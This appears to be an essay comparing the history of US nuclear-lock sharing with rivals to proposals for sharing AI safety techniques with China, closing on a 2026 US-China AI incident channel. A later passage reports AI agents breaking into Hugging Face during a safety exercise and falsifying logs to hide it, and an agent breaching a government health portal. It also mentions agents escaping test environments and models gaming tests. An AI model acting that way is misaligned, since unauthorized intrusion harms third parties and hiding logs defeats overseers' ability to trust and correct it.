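By July 2026 Hecker considered military and technical cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent". That month the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and two Chinese organizations brought experts together at a nuclear security training centre near Beijing that the two governments had built jointly. The group, which has met several times since 2018, discussed the use of artificial intelligence in guarding nuclear sites, the security of new types of reactor and the protection of nuclear facilities from attack. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the initiative, writes that participants agreed that people should be involved in every decision about AI at such facilities and that small reactors need extra protection.

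None of the published topics concerned warheads. The meetings keep some experts acquainted, but a team that wanted to adapt an American lock to a Chinese weapon would start with almost no working contacts.

### Four rival explanations

A government might share when it expects the gain in its own safety to outweigh the political harm and the value of any secrets it might lose. This explains the Soviet case well, since a speech carried almost no risk and the Soviet arsenal threatened the United States directly. It also explains why Congress paid to protect Russian warheads. Pakistan is harder to explain. The danger there seemed great, so by this reasoning the drawbacks must have been greater still, and officials did worry about weakening their case against Iran and about another A.Q. Khan selling the design. But anyone who already knows the outcome can find a drawback large enough to account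 for it. To test this explanation, historians would need estimates that officials made before they decided.

Alliances only partly explain which states the United States helped. The missile aid to France fits this explanation because it helped an ally strengthen its forces. But Russia, which was never an ally, received far more equipment for protecting warheads than France did, and Pakistan received no locks for its weapons even after it became a "major non-NATO ally" in 2004.

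The law explains the upper limit on sharing better than anything else. The Atomic Energy Act protected the design of American locks, and no recipient except Britain had the kind of agreement that would have allowed full disclosure. Legal advice was also a direct factor in the refusals to China in 1982 and to Pakistan after 2001. But the law cannot explain why, below that limit, the United States shared more with Russia than with China. Neither was an ally in 1994, the same Act applied to both, and both programs used unclassified information. Yet in December 1994 the United States signed an agreement with Russia on warhead safety, while it limited its laboratories' work with China to nuclear material. Congress had also just added a new exception to the Act, so the law itself partly reflected what politicians wanted.

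The recipient's command system may also matter. A government that stores its warheads apart from its missiles needs locks less urgently, and the readiness objection applies to it most strongly. This fits the American worry about Pakistan and perhaps the lack of urgency about China, which long stored most of its warheads separately. It does not explain the Soviet case, in which officials went ahead despite a similar warning about alerts. The command system is probably a better guide to what the recipient will accept. Pakistan's generals refused to have foreign locks on their weapons, while the Chinese asked for a lock and did not get one.

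### Whether the four outcomes are alike

Ding's comparison holds only if the help Russia received was similar to the help China and Pakistan did not receive. The next table separates the kinds of help and adds France.

| Country | General idea of a lock | Equipment outside the weapon | Lock inside the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Shared | None | None |
| France, from 1972 | Shared | Some help with command and control systems | None known |
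| China, 1982–1999 | No public evidence | Demonstrated at a civilian institute | Requested, not supplied |
| Russia, 1991–2014 | Already had locks | Shared on a large scale | None known |
| Pakistan, 2001–2007 | Reportedly discussed | Shared | Withheld |

The Russian success concerned access control and the monitoring of warheads in their containers, whereas the Pakistani refusal concerned permissive action links (PALs), the locks on the weapons themselves. Pakistan received a good deal of equipment for use outside the weapon despite its weak ties to the United States, and Russia did no better than Pakistan in obtaining PALs. In this table, the kind of help predicts the outcome at least as well as the strength of the ties does.

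Ding has a reasonable answer. Monitoring a warhead container was complicated and took American and Russian engineers years of joint testing, while American fences in Pakistan required much less joint work. His argument about tacit knowledge therefore applies to Russia. His argument about exposing one's own weapons applies only weakly, because the engineers tested their equipment in a mock depot and neither side had to show the other the inside of a warhead. None of the four cases provides an example of the hardest part of his claim, that strong ties can make it possible to share a device built into a weapon.

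The United States supplies Britain with non-nuclear warhead parts, including the system that arms and fires the warhead, and the two countries' weapons scientists have worked closely together since 1958. But Britain is also a close ally and has the legal agreement such sharing requires, so its case is not evidence that ties between scientists mattered more than alliance or law.

### Whether hostility explains both the ties and the refusals

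Governments that are hostile to each other restrict their scientists' travel and also refuse to share sensitive devices. Weak scientific ties and refusals to share would therefore occur together even if the ties had no effect on the decision to share. The Chinese case looks much like this. Washington's fear of espionage kept Chinese scientists out of Nevada, narrowed the exchange program and made it unlikely that anyone would approve sharing a lock with China. The Cox report then turned the same fear into a scandal that ended the contacts.

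Pakistan's case partly supports Ding's argument. After 2001 the American and Pakistani governments were partners in a war, but their weapons scientists had never worked together, and the United States did not share the locks. However, the partnership hid deep distrust, so Pakistan is not a clear example of friendly governments with weak scientific ties.

Russia is better evidence, because the scientists' symposia came before the warhead safety agreement. There, at least, ties did more than reflect official policy.

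Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. Its state was in crisis, Congress was paying for help, and it already had locks. Its experience was also much closer to that of the United States. Hecker counts 1,054 American nuclear tests, 715 Soviet ones and only 45 Chinese ones before the test ban, and says that the laboratories worked with the Russians as peers but that China would clearly have had more to learn. An American who spoke too freely was less likely to reveal something new to the Russians in Sarov than to the Chinese in Mianyang, the home of China's weapons academy. Only one of the three complex cases was a success, so any of these differences could explain it just as well as the ties could.

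### France and Russia's help to China

France is not among Ding's cases, but the early safety talks fit Ding's theory. When the talks began in 1972, French weapons scientists had few working ties with American ones, and the Americans explained the principles of PALs but withheld the details, as the theory predicts. But the formal guidance excluded both classes of protected data, so the legal limits would have led to the same result.

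The missile aid to France fits Ding's argument less well. Nixon decided to help before the technical teams had met, and they began discussing France's missile problems within months of his order. A president who wanted cooperation could evidently create the working ties himself. The example lies outside Ding's subject, because missile reliability is not a safeguard, but it suggests that a lack of ties may delay sharing for a few years rather than prevent it.

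There seems to be no detailed published critique of Ding's study yet. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a policy commentary, draws a similar lesson from PALs, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. It supports his argument but adds no new evidence about the cases.

New evidence might come from outside the United States. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992 and, according to Hecker, were still doing so in 2020. In a 1994 white paper, he guessed that China might by then have received help with PALs from Russia. Such a transfer would be a valuable test of the theory, because American law did not apply and Russian laboratories had only recently begun to build close ties with Chinese ones. The guess remains unconfirmed, and the Russian publications that Hecker describes deal mostly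 with weapons science and contain very little about safety or security.

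## What the nuclear record suggests about sharing AI safety techniques

Since about 2020, some American advisers and researchers have cited the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for sharing AI safety techniques with China or Russia. They reason that a dangerous AI failure in one country could harm others, as an accidental nuclear explosion could. The main disputes are whether AI has anything comparable to a lock and whether sharing these techniques would also make a rival's AI more capable.

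### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" in 2020. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a commissioner on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an American advisory body, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. His work on the commission dealt mainly with allies. In May 2020 he described that work, including proposals for a working group with other countries and for war games involving AI, on the podcast Eye on AI.

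*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), recommends research on features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an AI-enabled weapon. It suggests that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China, if appropriate. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter leaves out this suggestion.

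In an endnote, the commission doubted that AI had an equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that would reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system without greatly improving the system's military performance. If one appeared, the government would have to decide case by case whether to share it.

The chapter and its endnote describe two different devices. Like a PAL, a lock that stops a thief from launching an armed drone controls who can use the weapon. A restraint on the drone's own behaviour is closer to nuclear weapon safety, since the drone might attack the wrong target even after its authorized crew has entered the code.

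Locks are also harder to build into AI models that are not part of a weapon. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run it on other computers. A PAL gives troops time to recover a stolen warhead, but nobody can recover every copy of stolen weights. A thief can also retrain the model to ignore many of its restrictions.

### How AI writers describe the precedent

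Writers on AI often overstate what the United States gave the Soviet Union. The commission's endnote dates the sharing of PAL technology to the 1970s. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) refers to the sharing of "basic designs" in the early 1960s. The public record shows only that the United States described the lock to the Soviets in general terms in those years. Soviet negotiators showed no interest in hearing more during the talks that led to the 1971 agreement on accidental war.

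In a January 2025 commentary on engaging China, the research organization RAND says cooperation with the Soviet Union succeeded because experts had already been in contact. This fits the Russian exchanges of the 1990s, but in 1962 a public speech was enough without such contact. RAND also cites the readiness objection as a reason for withholding locks from Pakistan, but the administration refused mainly on legal grounds.

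The Soviet precedent is therefore weaker than these writers suggest. It shows that a government can safely tell a rival that a safeguard exists and why it wants one. It gives little guidance on sharing a training method or working together on a model. The laboratory exchanges with Russia are a better comparison for those.

### The case for keeping to nontechnical subjects

RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022, argued that the United States might want to make China's AI safer to protect itself, but that it would be safer to avoid technical cooperation. Its main reason was that AI safety research often leads to more capable AI. Some techniques directly improve both safety and capability. Others can be repurposed, as when developers use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack. Safety research can also produce insights that later help developers build more efficient models.

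RAND preferred subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour become a serious concern. It thought the United States might learn more from China on these subjects than on technical safety, where American researchers were clearly ahead. At the time, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had experience that Americans lacked.

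One objection is that China's skilled researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. RAND accepted that this was partly true but replied that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress became much faster. In 1962, by contrast, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to build its own PALs and had no reason to delay them.

Ding's study of nuclear safeguards suggests that a government should build ties between technical experts before it needs them. RAND also wanted early contact with Chinese experts. But talks on nontechnical subjects may not create the right ties. Los Alamos lost touch with many Chinese weapons scientists after Washington narrowed the subjects the lab could discuss. Talks on AI risk management could similarly connect regulators but not the engineers who train the models.

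The symposia with Russia in 1993 and 1994 offer a partial solution, because weapons specialists met there but kept to general subjects. AI engineers could likewise discuss how to investigate an accident without describing how they train their models. The subject would be relatively harmless, and the engineers could learn whom to trust.

American and Chinese AI researchers already have more contact than the two countries' weapons designers ever did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

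Such ties can also advance AI in general. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, which made it much easier to train neural networks with many layers. The laboratory was a commercial success for Microsoft and helped build China's AI industry. RAND worries about this kind of effect, although the team was working on image recognition rather than safety.

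### Technical work that rivals might share

Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical cooperation than RAND, but think its risks depend heavily on the subject. They identify four:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose sensitive information, for example about chemical or nuclear weapons.
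- It could give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

They find that verification (ways to check that another country is keeping an agreement) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work) may suit rivals particularly well. Both would let the two sides work on a common method without combining their most advanced models.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, a filter let the Americans measure a Soviet explosion without learning secrets about the bomb, which supports the case for verification. An AI equivalent would have to let an inspector confirm one fact, such as whether a developer had tested a model before release, without revealing the model's weights or training data.

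Inspectors cannot yet verify that AI weapons comply with an agreement, at least according to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the commission said that inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which states were unlikely to allow. It proposed research on weapons that keep tamper-proof records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. The records would have to be detailed enough to show a violation without revealing how the weapon operates in combat.

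A subject can also be safe to discuss but of little use. The American and Russian governments never used their laboratories' methods for confirming dismantlement. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of different subjects but leave the subjects' specific benefits to later research, so they do not show that work on verification would improve safety more than work on a riskier subject.

### Six techniques on the four levels

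The four levels of nuclear help can be adapted to AI by replacing the weapon with the model. The lowest level is still the general idea, and the second is procedures and training. The third is equipment outside the model, including computers and software, and the fourth is methods built into the model. The table places six kinds of safety help on these levels.

| Kind of help | Level | What it reveals about the giver | Whether it adds capability | Readiness objection |
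|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Procedures and training | Its failures, and perhaps what its models can do | Little, unless a report explains an attack in detail | Weak |
| Agreed danger thresholds | General idea, or procedures if developers must act on them | What it fears and perhaps how close its own models are | Very little | Moderate |
| Evaluation methods | Procedures, or equipment if it supplies the tests | What it can detect, and sometimes weapons secrets | Some, if developers train models on the tests | Moderate |
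| Protection of weights | Procedures and equipment outside the model | Its own defences, if they are similar | None | Weak |
| Training from human feedback | Methods built into the model | Little if already published, much if it shares data and settings | A lot | Strong |
| Interpretability | General idea if published, otherwise methods built into the model | The design of any private model it uses as an example | Sometimes | Moderate |

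**Incident reporting** is a low-level procedure, but it can reveal a lot. A rival who reads that an agent escaped from a test environment learns that the agent was capable of escaping and that the developer's controls failed. If the report also explains which weakness the agent used, someone else could exploit it before the developer fixes it. The side sharing the report can reduce this risk by describing the harm first and the technical cause later, though this would delay information the other side may need to prevent the same failure.

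**Agreed danger thresholds** reveal less, since two governments can agree that a certain ability is dangerous without saying whether their own models have it. But a government that had to notify its rival when one of its models crossed the threshold would disclose the state of its most advanced AI. The readiness objection also applies to some extent, because a developer might treat any model below the threshold as safe and release it with fewer precautions.

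Evaluation methods range from general advice to test questions. A government can explain that it tests whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons, but the questions and correct answers may contain information it wants to keep secret. Each country could therefore write its own questions, and the two rivals could compare only their procedures. This would still help both sides notice weak tests, such as those a model can pass by recognizing that it is being tested.

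Of the six, **protection of weights** is the most like a fence around a nuclear depot. An engineer can advise on guards, access rules and secure computers without seeing the model they protect. Both countries would benefit if criminals could not steal a dangerous model, but better protection would also make it harder for American intelligence to learn about Chinese models. The benefit would be limited because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights.

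**Training from human feedback** creates the clearest conflict between safety and capability. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to earn high scores. A common version uses this formula for the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

Chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

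If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. The formula is the same whether people prefer A for its honesty, its better computer code or its loyalty to a political party. RAND makes this point about Chinese Communist Party ideology, which developers could promote with the same technique that Americans might use to promote freedom and equality.

**Interpretability** research examines the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. It might eventually show whether a model is hiding a dangerous aim, which tests of its answers cannot fully rule out. RAND notes that this research has also inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. These designs were no safer than earlier ones, but they could help developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips.

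The levels are a less reliable guide to sharing in AI than in nuclear weapons. The design of an American lock is secret and belongs to the highest level, while a speech about locks is harmless. In AI, the basic method of training from human feedback also belongs to the highest level but has been public for years, whereas a detailed incident report may contain something the rival does not know. A government deciding what to share would therefore need to consider the information itself as well as its level.

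### Whether safer AI would be used more

RAND compares safety techniques to seat belts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. This is the readiness objection applied to AI. If Chinese developers could make their models more reliable, China might use them in weapons or power grids, where a remaining fault could start a crisis or cause an accident that affects other countries.

AI could make the problem worse because developers can copy a model quickly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious incident on any day. The company can expect about one incident every 100 days. A new technique then cuts the risk per agent tenfold, and customers trust the agents enough that the company runs 20,000. It can now expect an incident about every 50 days. A company with enough computers could add those 19,000 agents in a day,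 whereas Pakistan adds only a few nuclear warheads a year.

As with nuclear locks, the objection to sharing AI safety techniques depends on whether they cause wider use of AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 that military competition could push states to field new and untested AI systems quickly. If states would field these systems anyway, withholding safety techniques would leave each system riskier without reducing the number in use. The objection is more convincing where poor reliability is the main obstacle to using AI, as it may be in a power grid, than where a government is rushing to keep up with an enemy.

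The objection that sharing safety technology endorses the recipient's program is much weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. No treaty comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries from developing AI, and China already has some of the world's most advanced AI, so American help would not reward it for acquiring a forbidden technology.

### Private companies and public research

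The American government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, employed or paid their scientists, and decided what they could tell foreigners. Private companies now hold most of the detailed knowledge about the leading AI models. A president who wanted to share that knowledge with China would first have to persuade or compel the companies to hand it over, and they may worry more about helping a commercial competitor than about national security.

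The law also gives the American government less control over general AI knowledge than over nuclear weapon design. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret even if an engineer thinks of it independently. No such rule applies to AI research. American export controls restrict some chips and software, but generally not published research. A company can usually publish a safety method without government approval, which would give every country access to it at once.

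Much AI safety research is already public. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI from human preferences in 2017, and developers in many countries have since built on it, so refusing to explain the basic method to China would achieve nothing. The valuable knowledge is more likely to be tacit, such as how to choose the people who compare answers or how to notice that a model has learned to give answers they like instead of accurate ones. Thomas Schelling overlooked the same kind of difficulty when he remarked that the idea of a permissive action link was simple.

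Because software is easy to copy, any mistake in sharing it is hard to correct. The United States could stop sending spare parts for a foreign lock, but it could not take back a computer program, which the recipient could use in a weapon or pass to another country. Audits would be even less useful than in Pakistan, where Americans could not track most of the equipment they had supplied. Easy copying is an advantage when a technique is purely protective, because one good program could reach every developer at almost no cost.

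China might also distrust what it received, as Pakistan's generals distrusted American locks. Chinese engineers could read the code of an ordinary program before using it, but they would have much more trouble checking a trained model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and might change only in response to a rare phrase. Publishing the method and letting each country train its own model would avoid most of this problem.

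### Whether the giver has anything proven to offer

The comparison with locks also holds only if the United States has an AI safety technique that works. American PALs had reliability problems in the early 1960s, but engineers could test whether a lock stayed shut without the right code. Developers have no comparable test to show that an AI agent will stay within its limits in every situation.

Two incidents in 2026 show how far American developers are from having such a technique. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

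The attack on Hugging Face especially undermined the idea of a ready-made safeguard because it happened during a safety exercise. If China had already copied OpenAI's precautions for such exercises, it would have copied the weakness too.

These incidents suggest that the United States should be careful about presenting its own practices as a standard for others, particularly for agents that can use the internet. They do not show that all AI safety techniques fail, since better computer security might have stopped the agents even if their training had not.

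American developers might still have useful failures to share. Telling Chinese engineers that a certain isolation method fails would be a form of negative guidance, and could keep them from relying on it. It would also show a rival how to get past the defences of any American company still using that method. The US Department of Energy strictly limits access to information about the vulnerabilities of American nuclear weapons for a similar reason. An AI developer could fix the problem before explaining it, as computer security researchers often do with software faults.

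### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The two governments had already held limited talks on AI. Bucknall and colleagues list a discussion between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, the commission had recommended seeking such a commitment, while admitting that nobody could verify it. None of these steps required either country to share a safety technique.

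Officials discussed AI again during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

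On 25 September the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a separate channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of advanced AI and meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people, but the two governments were also using it for current systems.

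The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Arab48 reported that the announcement also did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States might have to tell China about the Hugging Face attack under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's.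 The Australian incident might meet neither threshold, because the portal belonged to a third country.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July shows why this matters, because OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would have been of little use before then, since the American government could not have explained an attack whose cause the company did not know.

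Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments will probably find accidents easier to report, because they can admit a technical failure without admitting hostile intent. But the affected country may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, so it would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

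The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war is a closer precedent for the AI incident-reporting channel than the permissive action link (PAL) is. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might cause a nuclear detonation and risk a war. They could agree to this without exchanging lock designs, which supports RAND's view that incident reporting is a good place to start. But nuclear accidents are rarer and easier to define than AI incidents, so the agreement is less helpful for setting the threshold at which an AI incident must be reported.

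Politics still limited a broader exchange. Trump did not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said cooperation was harder because China was close enough to believe it could catch up, but that talks could still help each government understand the risks.

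Bessent gave an update to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue. He said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. His reported remarks do not make clear whether the round of talks due by November had taken place, so there is no firm evidence that the agreement had produced a working channel by December.

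Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would go further than incident reporting and could include some of the methods RAND considers dual use. A general account of how each country tests its models would reveal little, but test questions on hacking or weapons could help a developer make its models better at those tasks. Bessent did not say how detailed the exchange would be or whether engineers from the AI companies would take part.
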